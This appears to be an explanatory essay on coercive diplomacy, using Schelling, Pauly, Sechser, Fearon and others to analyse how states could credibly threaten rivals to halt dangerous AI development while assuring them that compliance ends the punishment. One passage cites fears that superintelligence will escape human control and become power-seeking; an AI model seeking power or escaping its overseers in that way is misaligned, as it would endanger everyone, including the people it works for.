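# Making Threats to Stop AI Development Credible While Reassuring the Target

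## Threats, assurances and the idea of forcing a halt to AI

Coercion, in international politics, means getting a target to do what you want by threatening or inflicting pain that it can avoid by complying. Governments practise it through sanctions, blockades, bombing and the threat of any of these, and they have often used it against nuclear weapons programmes. Under a newer proposal, one state or a group of states would threaten another to stop it from developing AI systems that the threatening side considers too dangerous to exist, or too dangerous in a rival's hands. For this to work, as with any coercive threat, the target has to believe both that defiance will bring punishment and that compliance will bring relief.

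In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that the warning "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener also hears the implied "And if you stop I won't." Someone who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. Schelling allowed one exception, where stopping puts the target out of range and so makes a promise unnecessary.

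The political scientist Reid Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls the implied half of a threat "coercive assurance". This is the promise, stated or not, that the party making the threat will withhold or end the punishment if the target complies. A threat can lack this assurance. When the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, someone asked a senior official in the Bush administration what Iran should learn from the war, and the official replied, "Take a number." The official implied that Iran might be next but did not indicate how it could avoid that. Pauly thinks officials habitually neglect assurance. In the US National Security Strategy documents published since 1987, he counted, on average, thirteen times as many threats as coercive assurances. Governments may give assurances in private, so the count is only a rough guide to what targets hear.

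### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence is coercion that aims to keep a target from starting something. Compellence, a term Schelling proposed, aims to make a target stop or undo something it is already doing.

Thomas Schelling explained the difference between deterrence and compellence with two cars. A driver who parks across a road can sit still, and whoever comes along decides whether to crash. A driver who wants the parked car to move must drive at it so fast that he can no longer stop and only the other driver can prevent the collision. A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, but a compellent threat needs a deadline. If the deadline is too short, the target cannot comply in time, and if it is too long, the target can ignore it. A compellent demand is also harder to specify, because "Go back" does not state how far, whereas "Stop where you are" is a complete instruction.

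Compellence also needs stronger assurances than deterrence. A deterrer shows good faith every day that the target stays back and is not attacked. A compeller often has to begin the punishment to show that it is serious, and must then persuade the target that it will stop if the target complies. The target has to give up something it values before it learns whether the coercer will keep its word. A coercer who says "move back a mile" must also promise not to demand a second mile, and Schelling could think of only one way to demonstrate that in advance, which was a long record of keeping such promises. A coercer that has kept its bargains and made no new demands of targets that complied has a reputation for restraint.

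A demand that another country halt its AI development is mostly compellence, because the development is already under way. How hard the demand is to state depends on what the coercer forbids. Schelling observed that the question of "how much" may not arise when the unwanted activity is discrete and well defined, such as fishing inside a twelve-mile limit, but does arise with support for insurgents, which is complex and hard to observe. A ban on training runs above a stated amount of computing power resembles the fishing limit, and if nobody has yet crossed the threshold, the threat is close to plain deterrence. A ban on "dangerous AI research" is more like a ban on supporting insurgents, because the target could not tell when it had complied and the coercer could always find something more to object to.

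### Promises that resemble coercive assurance

A promise to an ally is a commitment to defend it against an attack by somebody else. A coercer cannot honestly make a general claim of peaceful intent, because it does intend to harm the target if the target refuses.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, propose that the United States show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other nations, so that those nations have less reason to attack before America gets it. One method is a public vow, which creates an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home or abroad for breaking a public threat or promise. Patell and Guest doubt that this cost would be high enough, because a decisive advantage might matter far more to an aggressive government than its reputation. In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja expect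 that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. Coercive assurance requires less trust, because it covers only one punishment and one demand. It comes from the side making the threat, so if China threatened American data centres, China would have to give the coercive assurance, while the United States would be giving assurances of peaceful use.

Rewards differ from both threats and assurances. Pauly treats lifting sanctions as ending a punishment, while many analysts group it with bribes and side payments as a "carrot". The distinction matters in a negotiation because extra money does little to persuade a target that expects the bombing to continue whatever it does.

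### Three things a target may doubt

A target deciding whether to give in may doubt that the current punishment will end even if it complies, expect new demands to follow, or suspect that the coercer really wants to overthrow it.

Pauly uses the term coercive assurance only for the first of these worries. The coercer may be lying, as Japan was when it kept its diplomats negotiating with the United States in 1941 after deciding on war. An honest coercer may also be unable to keep its promise. One possible reason is entangled demands, where several demands are tied to the same punishment, so meeting one brings no relief. Another is a spoiler, an ally, legislature or agency that may punish the target even after it has met the coercer's demands. Much of this stems from what Pauly calls the assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a threat more believable make the promise to stop less believable.

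Fear of further demands is a commitment problem, in which a bargain both sides would accept fails because one side will later have reason to break it. Concessions often create that reason by weakening the side that makes them. When Czechoslovakia ceded the Sudetenland to Germany in 1938, it also gave up its border fortifications. Hawaii's sugar industry came to depend on American buyers after an 1876 trade agreement, and Washington later used that dependence to demand exclusive rights to Pearl Harbor. A country that shut down its leading AI programme would have similar grounds for worry if it thought others treated it with care because of the programme.

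Pauly writes of demands for regime change that "Targets do not commit suicide for fear of death." An open demand of this kind leaves nothing to bargain over. Merely suspecting that goal can do the same damage, because rulers who think an enemy is determined to remove them will see any concession as helping it do so.

Coercers can answer these doubts with two kinds of statement. A declaration of limited aims sets out what the coercer demands and what it does not seek, which addresses the fears of new demands and of overthrow. For example: "We want this cluster of chips shut down, and we do not seek a change of government or an end to your civilian AI." This follows Schelling's point in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that the victim has to know what is wanted and may need assurance about what is not. An exit condition states what the target must do, or what must be true, for the pressure to end,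 which addresses the fear that the punishment will go on regardless. For example: "The sanctions lapse on the day inspectors confirm that the cluster has no power." Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a roughly similar check as a last resort, in which states disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries see that they are off.

A coercer's declaration that its aims are limited and its stated condition for lifting sanctions are each weak without the other. A target that hears only the declaration does not know when the sanctions will stop. A target that hears only the exit condition can end these sanctions but may face new ones a month later. Both statements are also only words, and a coercer planning to cheat can make them as easily as an honest one.

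Schelling pointed out that an exit condition has to fit the pace of the punishment. A government cannot usefully run a six-week bombing campaign and offer to stop once the other side has been quiet for six months. Abstaining from AI development is also compliance that takes time, since the coercer wants it to last. For such cases Schelling thought the coercer needs a pledge, a hostage or the ability to resume the pressure. He also separated demands for deeds from demands for results, such as a father's demand for better school grades. Whether a result has been achieved is open to argument. This problem arises in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation that wants to prevent superintelligence. Under a note to the draft, force may be used only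 to prevent superintelligence and should stop once the threat is clearly gone. That exit condition is a result, and the states using force would presumably be the ones to judge it.

Complying with a compellent threat looks like submission, and stating the demand precisely in public can make that submission more obvious. Critics attacked President Johnson in 1965 for bombing North Vietnam without making his objectives clear. Schelling answered that vague demands, though hard to understand, can be less embarrassing to comply with, and he suggested conveying the precise terms privately. Private terms would make it easier for a proud government to give in, but they would also remove the audience that might hold the coercer to its promise.

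Coercion can work without perfect assurance. In the profile *Reid Pauly*, Pauly told Jonathan Edel-Hänni (2018) that assurance is "always really hard, and yet people strike coercive bargains anyway."

### Why anyone would coerce over AI

The idea of forcing a halt to AI is driven by two fears about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses both. The first is that a rival will build superintelligence first and gain a decisive advantage, perhaps even the means to neutralise other countries' nuclear weapons. The paper notes that states facing such a prospect have historically resorted to preventive war. The second is that whoever builds superintelligence will lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, including the government making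 the threats. In a 2023 survey cited in the paper, forty percent of the AI researchers surveyed saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. A government worried only about its rival can demand that the rival stop while its own laboratories carry on, but the target will then reasonably suspect a bid for supremacy. A government worried about loss of control has reason to stop as well, which would make its claim to limited aims much easier to believe.

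Coercion also needs something to threaten, which AI development currently provides. Barnett notes that the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, sit in relatively few large data centres, and that a small number of factories make virtually all the high-end ones. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so an outsider can find the work, threaten it and check whether it has stopped. The same concentration makes possible what many call AI nonproliferation, the effort to prevent the development or spread of dangerous AI capabilities, or of the chips and knowledge needed for them. Barnett expects this opportunity to narrow through smuggling, training spread across many small sites, and better algorithms, which by various estimates cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A finished model is much harder to threaten effectively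 because it can run on a few chips, anyone holding it can copy it, and its owner may have no way to prove that every copy is gone. A target can therefore show that it has met an exit condition against training a model more easily than one that requires deleting it.

### Who might threaten whom

Most writing on the subject pairs the United States with China, and either country could be the one making the threat. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, supporters of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence arrangement in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for superintelligence, want Washington to make clear that it will retaliate against a rival's destabilising project. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* instead describes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and adds that the logic holds for any pair of rivals.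 Patell and Guest also worry that adversaries could take preventive action against the United States. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* raises the concern that data centres may draw more attention from adversaries who want to harm their rivals.

On 27 August 2026 Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that handles most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), reported that he recommended exercises to test when and how the United States should intervene to stop China from getting AGI first, along with a diplomatic channel to Beijing. At an online event on 4 September he discussed options ranging from diplomacy and cyber operations to military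 strikes on Chinese data centres, and he acknowledged that strikes could lead to full-scale war. Joe Wilkins (2026) reported the proposal in English the same day, in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. Hu Xijin, former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, replied on 5 September that China should treat such a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate as far as the American mainland. Hu's threat is ordinary deterrence, and it implies the assurance that China will not retaliate if there is no strike. Neither man spoke for a government, and Washington and Beijing were then preparing their first formal talks on AI safety.

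Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that leaders might still risk war, as the United States did over Cuba in 1962, if they could see the other side's AI improving itself at runaway speed. They also think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war.

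A coalition of states that had agreed to limit AI might instead threaten a country that refused to join. Barnett thinks the coalition might be able to manage a few such holdouts through diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force. A holdout without nuclear weapons could do little to hurt the coalition, so it would have good reason to believe the threat. It would also have little power to make the coalition keep its promise afterwards.

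## Models of coercion: why a target that believes the threat may still refuse

In the simplest model of coercion, the coercer makes a threat and the target gives in or defies it. If the target gives in, the game ends in peace. If it defies the threat, the coercer either punishes it or backs down. The target refuses only if it thinks the coercer is bluffing or thinks it can bear the punishment, so in this model the solution to failed coercion is always a more believable or more painful threat.

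Pauly adds a second decision to the simple model. After the target gives in, the coercer chooses again whether to punish it, and the target considers that choice before making its own. Many scholars skipped this step because they assumed that a coercer that already has what it wanted should have no reason to punish, since punishment hurts the punisher too. That reasoning fits bombing better than sanctions, because a government can leave existing sanctions in place by doing nothing, while lifting them may mean a fight with its own legislature.

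### The compliance rule

Pauly draws this sequence as a decision tree without numbers, and adding them gives a rule. Let V be the value to the target of continuing the activity that the coercer wants to stop, and C the cost to the target of the punishment. Let q_d be the chance, in the target's own estimate, that it will suffer the punishment if it defies the demand, and q_c the chance that it will suffer the punishment even if it complies. On average, defiance gives the target V − q_d × C, and compliance gives it −q_c × C. The target therefore complies only if

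(q_d − q_c) × C > V

A more believable threat raises q_d, and a more painful one raises C. Neither change helps if q_c rises as fast, because the target acts on the gap between q_d and q_c. The figures in the table are invented for illustration, and V is 40 throughout.

| Coercer's posture | q_d | q_c | C | (q_d − q_c) × C | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.8 | 0.1 | 100 | 70 | complies |
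| Harsher | 0.95 | 0.6 | 100 | 35 | refuses |
| Harsher, with a heavier punishment | 0.95 | 0.6 | 150 | 52.5 | complies |

The harsher posture makes punishment for defiance almost certain, but the target now refuses because it thinks it will probably be punished even if it complies. Increasing the punishment to 150 makes the target comply again, because reducing its chance of being punished now matters more. But whatever makes a punishment heavier, such as a larger force or a wider coalition, can also make it harder to call off. If q_c rose from 0.6 to 0.7 as a result, the left side would drop to 37.5 and the target would refuse again. If punishment is equally likely whether the target complies or defies, making it more severe cannot induce compliance.

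The promise not to punish a target that complies does not have to be very credible. If a target would lose 40 by complying and 100 by being punished, and was certain that defiance would be punished, it would comply as long as it put the chance of being punished anyway below 60 percent. This helps explain how enemies who distrust each other still strike coercive bargains. The chances of punishment after defiance and after compliance are both the target's own estimates, though, so an honest coercer gains nothing from its honesty if the target doesn't believe it.

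The rule simplifies by assuming that the punishment hurts as much after compliance as after defiance, and that the target judges each option by its average outcome. It also leaves out rewards. In the table's second row, a payment worth a little more than 5 would change the target's mind. However, a target that doubts the coercer's word about sanctions will probably doubt its word about money too.

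### Why punishment might follow compliance

A government that has already decided on war may still issue an ultimatum, because a refusal lets it blame the target for the fighting. A coercer may also see some benefit in hitting a target that has complied, because doing so weakens a rival further or warns others. After Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, Henry Kissinger called for air strikes even after the United States had secured the crew's release. Pauly quotes him as wanting to make clear that "it is we who define the hazards."

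Honest coercers can also fail, and entangled demands are a common reason. Suppose a government loses 100 from sanctions imposed over both a weapons programme it values at 40 and a militia it values at 70. Giving up only one brings no relief, and giving up both means losing 110, so the government keeps both. If the coercer split the sanctions into two halves of 50 and tied one to each demand, the government would give up the programme and keep the militia.

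Pauly calls this remedy "disentangling demands". Leaders who separate their demands have to rank them and disappoint the groups whose demands come lower. A coercer looking for a pretext to attack would be unlikely to bother, so separating the demands is some evidence of good faith.

A separate deal can still fail when a new dispute breaks out. In August 2023 the United States agreed to unfreeze $6 billion of Iranian oil revenue in exchange for five American detainees, with the money going to Qatar, which would oversee its release. Iran freed the prisoners, but before it had used any of the money, Hamas, the Palestinian group that Iran supports, attacked Israel, and the United States pressed Qatar to freeze the funds again. Iran lost access to the money even though it had done everything the deal required and a third country held the funds.

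The coercer may also lose control of its own side. Gathering allies makes a threat more severe and easier to believe, but it also gives more parties the power to punish. If the leading coercer wants the target to cap a programme, an ally that wants the programme abolished could spoil the bargain, while an ally that would have settled for less than a cap makes it safer. In 1757 the French general Montcalm agreed to let the British garrison at Fort William Henry leave after it surrendered, but his Native allies, whose only pay was plunder, attacked the departing column. Legislatures can cause similar trouble. A 2017 act of Congress restricted the president's ability to lift certain sanctions on Russia, which reduced the value of any promise to lift them.

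A coercer can manage spoilers by buying them off, leaving them out of secret talks or openly restraining them. Pauly thinks even temporary exclusion helps, because a spoiler can prevent a bargain more easily than it can undo one. He also borrows a suggestion from Schelling and Robert Jervis that an adversary may learn most from what it overhears. A target that watches a coercer argue with its own hawkish ally has better evidence than one that receives a letter promising to restrain that ally.

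Finally, conceding can itself be dangerous. A state that admits to a secret weapons programme reveals that it has been lying, and the coercer may conclude that it asked for too little or that bargaining with the target is pointless. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, whom Pauly cites, calls a version of this the "cheater's dilemma". Even a sincere coercer cannot rule out such a reaction, because it does not know how it will respond to facts it has not yet learned. The remedy is to show the target beforehand what the coercer already knows, as Britain and the United States did with Libya before the 2003 agreement on its nuclear programme. A government ordered to declare its hidden AI data centres would face the same danger, and the coercer could reduce it by first handing over a list of the sites it already knows about.

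### How general the assurance dilemma is

Several of these dangers grow as the threat becomes more believable. An army massed on a border shows resolve, but it looks equally like preparation for an invasion that will come whatever the target does. A leader who assembles a coalition or writes sanctions into law strengthens the threat by making it harder to back down, but may then be unable to end the punishment alone. Military strength also makes threats more believable, but a very strong state risks little by striking a country that has already complied.

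Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. A state that is more likely to win a war is also more willing to threaten one again, so its target will expect more demands after this one. They also discuss Max Abrahms's work on terrorist groups, which traces the problem to a psychological tendency to infer extreme aims from extreme methods. Violence that convinces a government the group will strike again also convinces it that no concession will satisfy the group.

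The trade-off between credible threats and credible assurances may not always hold. In his doctoral thesis, *Stop or I'll shoot, comply and I won't*, Pauly (2019) proposed that the credibility of threats and the credibility of assurances do not always move together, though his later book centres on the trade-off. Cebul and colleagues leave open whether extra power helps or hurts on balance, but they think a reputation for restraint makes promises more believable without weakening threats.

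Under the compliance rule, a step that strengthens the threat helps as long as it raises q_d by more than it raises q_c. In the table's second row, q_d rose by 0.15 but q_c rose by 0.5. If q_c had risen only from 0.1 to 0.2, the harsher posture would have been an improvement. How far each chance moves is an empirical question.

### Fear of the next demand

The rule treats the crisis as a one-time event. Other theorists think the target also considers what it will lose in later disputes if it gives in. If L is that loss, the target complies only when (q_d − q_c) × C is greater than V + L. The moderate coercer in the table, who scored 70 against 40, would fail if the target expected L to be 35, since V + L would then be 75. Scholars disagree about where L comes from, and the source determines how much a declaration of limited aims can reduce it.

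In *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010), L, the target's loss from giving in, is the loss of its reputation for toughness. A weak state that gives in to a strong one teaches others that it can be pushed, so it may fight a war it expects to lose in order to discourage further demands. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, interprets Finland's resistance to the Soviet Union this way. Sechser recommends that the stronger side offset the loss with side payments or demand less, though he adds that military strength makes such costs harder for a challenger to judge.

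On this theory, a declaration may calm a target's fear of the coercer that issues it, but not its fear of a third country that is planning its own demands and has promised nothing. Hiding the concession might do more. Pauly's 2019 thesis accordingly listed "reducing visibility", for example by letting targets plausibly deny that they gave in. The 2025 book lists the sharing of knowledge in its place. Pauly also argues against the reputation theory that a target gains little by protecting its reputation for future crises if doing so means losing what it values today.

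Fearon describes a different source of L, the commitment problem, using the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and with no sheriff to enforce a promise, neither can believably promise not to. They may fail to agree even if they understand each other perfectly. States are in a similar position when a concession would leave the state making it much weaker.

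Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. Suppose that two states dispute something worth 1, that war would destroy a fraction d of it, and that a concession would raise the coercer's chance of winning a war from p to p + Δ. A target that fights now can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). If it concedes, the stronger coercer can later insist on everything it could gain by fighting, which is (p + Δ)(1 − d), and the target keeps the rest. For states that care enough about the future, fighting now is the better choice when

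Δ × (1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the target prefers to fight only if the concession would shift the odds by more than 25 percentage points. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough to make it prefer fighting. The commitment problem is therefore weakest where war would be most destructive, although a target can refuse without intending to fight, hoping that the coercer will also avoid war.

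Powell also reports Fearon's surprising result that the two sides never fight if each small concession shifts the balance of power only a little. The coercer makes one small demand after another, and each time the target finds conceding slightly less bad than war. The target avoids war this way but may lose a great deal. Bargaining breaks down when a single concession shifts the balance sharply, as when a state gives up a mountain pass.

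Even a sincere declaration does little to solve this commitment problem, because the coercer may have every reason to drop it once the target is weak. What the coercer demands matters more. A country that dismantled its only large cluster of AI chips might suffer the kind of sudden shift in power that Powell describes, while one that agreed to a ceiling on the size of its next training run would probably give up less. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that the commitment problem creates a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops it.

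Cebul and colleagues explain refusal more simply. The target expects further demands whether it complies or resists, so it may as well keep what it has for as long as it can. In terms of the rule, q_c is nearly as high as q_d. Cebul and colleagues cite Thomas Christensen, who argued in a study of the Korean War that once American troops crossed the 38th parallel in October 1950, Mao believed war with the United States was inevitable and dismissed later American promises of restraint.

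If they are right, a declaration is about as reassuring as the coercer's record. A record of restraint can reassure the target because it suggests that the coercer's ambitions are limited, and because breaking a promise now would make the coercer's next target harder to persuade. The record can fade, and observers may credit it to a particular leader instead of the state, in which case an election could erase much of its value. Their survey experiment, which put Americans in the position of the target, is discussed with the other experiments.

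### The size of the demand

Some coercers ask for too much. *Coercion, Survival, and War* attributes many failures to a mismatch between threats and demands, including demands so severe that conceding would put the target's survival at risk. Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, explains why strong states are especially prone to this mistake. In his ultimatum model, the coercer names a demand, and the two sides go to war if the target refuses. A larger demand gains the coercer more if accepted but is more likely to be refused. A powerful coercer fears war less, so it asks for more and may fail more often. A coercer that knows its target is resolute asks for less, so the model yields the odd result that coercion succeeds more often against resolute targets.

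In 1939 Stalin wanted bases and islands from Finland to protect Leningrad, and his negotiators pointed at a map and kept asking, "would you perhaps give up this island?" Sechser thinks Stalin hardly moved from his original demands because he did not believe the Finns would stand up to Soviet power. Perhaps 127,000 Soviets died in the war that followed, and Finland ceded more than Stalin had first asked for. The Finns may have been concerned about their reputation, and the Soviets may also have overestimated their own leverage, but a single case cannot show which mattered more.

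Declaring limited aims should help most when the real demand is modest but the target imagines a larger one, because the declaration then lowers V. If the coercer does want a change of government, stating its aims accurately will only confirm the target's fears.

Even honest moderation can weaken a threat. Trager's *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* shows that the size of a demand can be informative even though it is only a statement. A coercer that is reluctant to fight avoids demanding everything, because it might lose the smaller deal it could have had. A sweeping demand can therefore convince the target that the coercer is serious, while an offer of compromise suggests some lack of resolve. Suppose a declaration lowers q_c from 0.4 to 0.2 and q_d from 0.8 to 0.7. The gap between them still widens from 0.4 to 0.5, so the declaration is worth making. If q_d had dropped to 0.5,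 the gap would have narrowed to 0.3 and the declaration would have done harm.

### When words are more than cheap talk

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker can make it or break it without penalty. Fearon added cheap talk to a model in which one state seizes some territory and the other decides whether to fight. The state that might fight may first announce whatever it likes about its vital interests. The announcement has no effect, because the other side knows that a state would say whatever led to the smallest seizure, whether or not it was willing to fight. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German state secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg."

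Promises to stop have the same weakness, because honest and dishonest coercers alike want the target to disarm. The demand itself is easier to believe, because a coercer that wants a certain facility closed gains nothing by naming another one. The target can usually believe "We want this cluster of chips shut down" without further support, although the coercer may be haggling over the amount. It needs more support to believe "and we want nothing else."

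A costly signal works only if an insincere state would be reluctant to send it. Fearon's examples, such as mobilising troops or signing alliance treaties, all show willingness to fight. Showing willingness to stop takes other measures, and Pauly's remedies are good candidates because a coercer bent on war has little reason to separate its demands or restrain its most aggressive ally. An exit condition likewise becomes more credible if the coercer writes it into law so that the sanctions expire without a vote to renew them, because breaking the promise then takes effort.

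Words alone are sometimes useful. Fearon allows that they can signal readiness to negotiate seriously, and that states can build reputations if they deal with each other often enough in similar circumstances. Trager's *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* cites Anne Sartori's argument that states take diplomatic statements seriously because other states will ignore the later statements of a state caught lying. Pauly notes that promises made without tying one's hands can still bring more cooperation than no promises.

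### Promises made in public

Audience costs are the best-known way to penalise leaders for breaking their word. The standard argument, which *Accountability of politicians in international crises and the nature of audience cost* summarises, applies them to threats. Andrew Kydd and Roseanne McManus (2015) applied them to promises. In their model, as Cebul and colleagues describe it, two sides dispute a good and leaders face a domestic penalty for failing to uphold a public assurance.

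Suppose a country has a 70 percent chance of winning a disputed province by force, and war would bring losses equal to 20 percent of the province's value. It will not settle for less than half the province. Its leader then publicly promises not to attack if the other side hands over 40 percent, and attacking after that would lose her support worth another 10 percent. War would then leave her with a net gain of only 40 percent, so she can accept the offer and keep her word. The promise lets the other side secure peace with a smaller concession. Pauly reads Kydd and McManus as recommending explicit assurances in crises that would otherwise lead to war.

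The model depends on the audience punishing the leader. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, found hardly any evidence of such punishment in crises since 1945. Trager and Vavreck, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, did find audience costs in a randomised experiment on presidential approval. Presidents can make these costs very large before fighting starts, even large enough to give them a reason to fight wars they will not win. Party loyalty also strongly affected how people judged the president. A concession from the foreign state raised approval more than any other outcome, which gives a president some reason to announce a success and stop there.

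Most of this research concerns leaders who fail to carry out a threat. A public that dislikes the target may object far less to a leader who punishes it after it has complied, especially if the leader says that the target cheated. A precise exit condition makes that excuse harder to use. If the coercer has said that sanctions will end when inspectors confirm a facility has no power, voters and allies can check whether the condition has been met, which they could not do if the coercer had only demanded "responsible behaviour".

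The target's leaders, like the coercer's, face a political penalty for backing down, known as an audience cost. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) models repeated crises in which a country will accept a large audience cost today only if it expects the peace to last. A public ultimatum therefore raises the penalty for complying and gives the target's leaders more reason to worry about whether the coercer will keep its side of the bargain.

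### Promises made in private

Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, builds a crisis game in which both the threatening and the threatened state have a domestic audience, and finds that private threats can compel as effectively as public ones. Private threats are less believable because the leader making them has staked nothing in public. But they do not stir up opinion in the threatened country, and its leaders can give in without humiliation.

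Under the compliance rule, a private demand can succeed where a public one fails, even if it weakens both the threat and the promise. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the activity is worth 40 to the target and that its leaders would lose another 35 by yielding to a public demand. The moderate coercer's score of 70 is below the total of 75, so the target refuses. If the demand is private, q_d falls from 0.8 to 0.7 and q_c rises from 0.1 to 0.2, which lowers the score to 50. But the leaders no longer lose the 35, so the target would give up only 40 by yielding, and it complies.

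Secrecy also keeps potential spoilers away from the talks, though a spoiler that does not know about the promise will not feel bound by it. A coercer could declare publicly that it does not seek to overthrow the target's government, but settle the terms of compliance privately. That would stake its reputation on the broad promise without making the target's concessions public.

*The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (2018) uses machine learning on more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963 to compare Soviet statements with the White House's judgements of Soviet resolve. Soviet actions influenced those judgements most, followed by private statements and then public ones. The study measured belief in Soviet resolve, so it bears on q_d, but it leaves open whether private promises to stop would have influenced the White House as much.

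## Datasets of military threats and sanctions

Political scientists have tried to settle such questions by collecting past threats and counting how many worked. Most report that threats fail more often than they succeed. Pauly opens his book with success rates of 18, 29 or 31 percent for threats by the United States, depending on the study, and 36 percent for coercers with larger military budgets than their targets. He finds these low rates surprising, because strong states ought to be good at frightening weak ones. But the four figures are based on different definitions of a threat and of success, so they do not estimate the same quantity.

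### Where the figures come from

The 18 percent comes from *Force without War* (Blechman and Kaplan, 1978), which examined 215 occasions after the Second World War when the United States made a show of force. According to a speaker at Brookings (2020), these included cases in which Washington threatened force, hinted at it or otherwise used its military without lethal fire. The American aims varied widely, and Blechman and Kaplan asked how far each move had helped to achieve them. That is a looser question than whether a target met a demand, and some of these moves may have carried no demand.

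The 29 percent success rate, or two successes in seven attempts, comes from George and Simons's *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy*. The book covers seven American attempts: Japan in 1941, where the pressure backfired, Laos, Cuba, North Vietnam, Nicaragua, Libya, and Kuwait in 1990 and 1991. George counted only what he called defensive threats, which try to stop or reverse something the opponent has begun. He excluded what he called blackmail, in which a state uses threats to take something of value from a victim. Seven cases are too few for a reliable rate. Even if they were a random draw from a larger population, two successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 4 and 71 percent.

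The 31 percent is from the political scientist Robert Art, who edited a 2003 volume on American coercive diplomacy with Patrick Cronin. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which published the book, describes it as covering at least eight cases since the end of the Cold War. The targets were groups as well as states, and the pressure could be a threat or a limited use of force. USIP also reported Art as saying that American coercive diplomacy had met its objective only 20 percent of the time. Neither figure is a whole number of eighths, so he must have counted several attempts within some cases or added cases from elsewhere. Art warned that success was hard to define because objectives often change during the coercion. This is also a problem for the target, which may expect an objective that has changed once to change again.

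*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 163 threats in which the coercer spent more on its military than the target did. The target complied in full with 59 of them, or 36 percent.

Other counts put coercion's success rate higher. The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* (2020) covers more than 100 American attempts between 1991 and 2018, which succeeded about as often as they failed. Haun's *On Death Ground* (2010) found that great powers had successfully coerced weak states in just over half of their crises since the First World War. In a note, Pauly cites Alexander Downes's calculation that the success rate averages 35 percent across the major studies.

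| Study | Cases | What counts as an attempt | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blechman and Kaplan | 215 US shows of force | Military moves without lethal fire | American objectives served | 18% |
| George and Simons | 7 US cases, 1941–1991 | Threats to stop or reverse an action | Opponent persuaded without full-scale force | 29% |
| Art | At least 8 US cases after the Cold War | Threats or limited force against a state or group | American objective met | 31% (or 20%) |
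| Sechser | 163 threats by stronger coercers, 1918–2001 | Explicit demand with a threat of force | Full compliance | 36% |
| Stimson Center | Over 100 US cases, 1991–2018 | Shows of force and operations short of war | American policy goal achieved | About 50% |
| Haun | Great powers against weak states since the First World War | Threats or limited force | Weak state complied | Just over 50% |

The same case can count as a success or a failure depending on how success is defined. In 1990 the United States demanded that Iraq leave Kuwait, Iraq refused, and American-led forces drove it out after six weeks of combat. Sechser counts this as a failed threat, even though the United States got what it wanted, because the point of a threat is to win without fighting. Jakobsen (2007), in *Coercive Diplomacy*, likewise judges that coercion of the Taliban failed in 2001 when the United States moved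 from limited to full-scale force. Sechser also does not credit American threats with Iran's release of the embassy hostages in 1981, because the United States was no longer threatening force by then.

### Sechser's dataset of compellent threats

Sechser built his dataset because research on threats had concentrated on deterrence. He searched the political science journals published between 1960 and 2006 and found 152 articles with "deterrence" or "deterrent" in the title and four with "compellence" or "compellent". His Militarized Compellent Threats dataset holds 210 cases from November 1918 to 2001. In each, one state explicitly demanded that another make some material change and threatened military force if it refused.

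Requiring a material change separates compellence from deterrence. In 1950 Zhou Enlai, China's premier, warned the United States not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. Sechser leaves this warning out because American troops had not yet crossed, although Washington had already approved the crossing. By the same rule, a warning against an AI training run that a government had approved but not begun would be deterrence, while a demand to shut down a run in progress would be compellence. Sechser also leaves out threats between countries already at war, threats against rebels and terrorists, and cases where a state seized something first and then told the owner to accept the loss.

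Sechser counts each threat of force as one case, however many demands come with it. A long list of Japanese demands on China in 1936 is a single case, while the quarrels over German reparations after the First World War make several, because Britain and France issued a new threat with each new demand. He includes threats that look insincere in hindsight, including those by governments that meant to attack whatever the target did, because the target could not be sure of that at the time. He does not require a deadline, though Schelling thought a compellent threat had to have one. Sechser found that coercers rarely set explicit deadlines, since leaders like to keep their options open.

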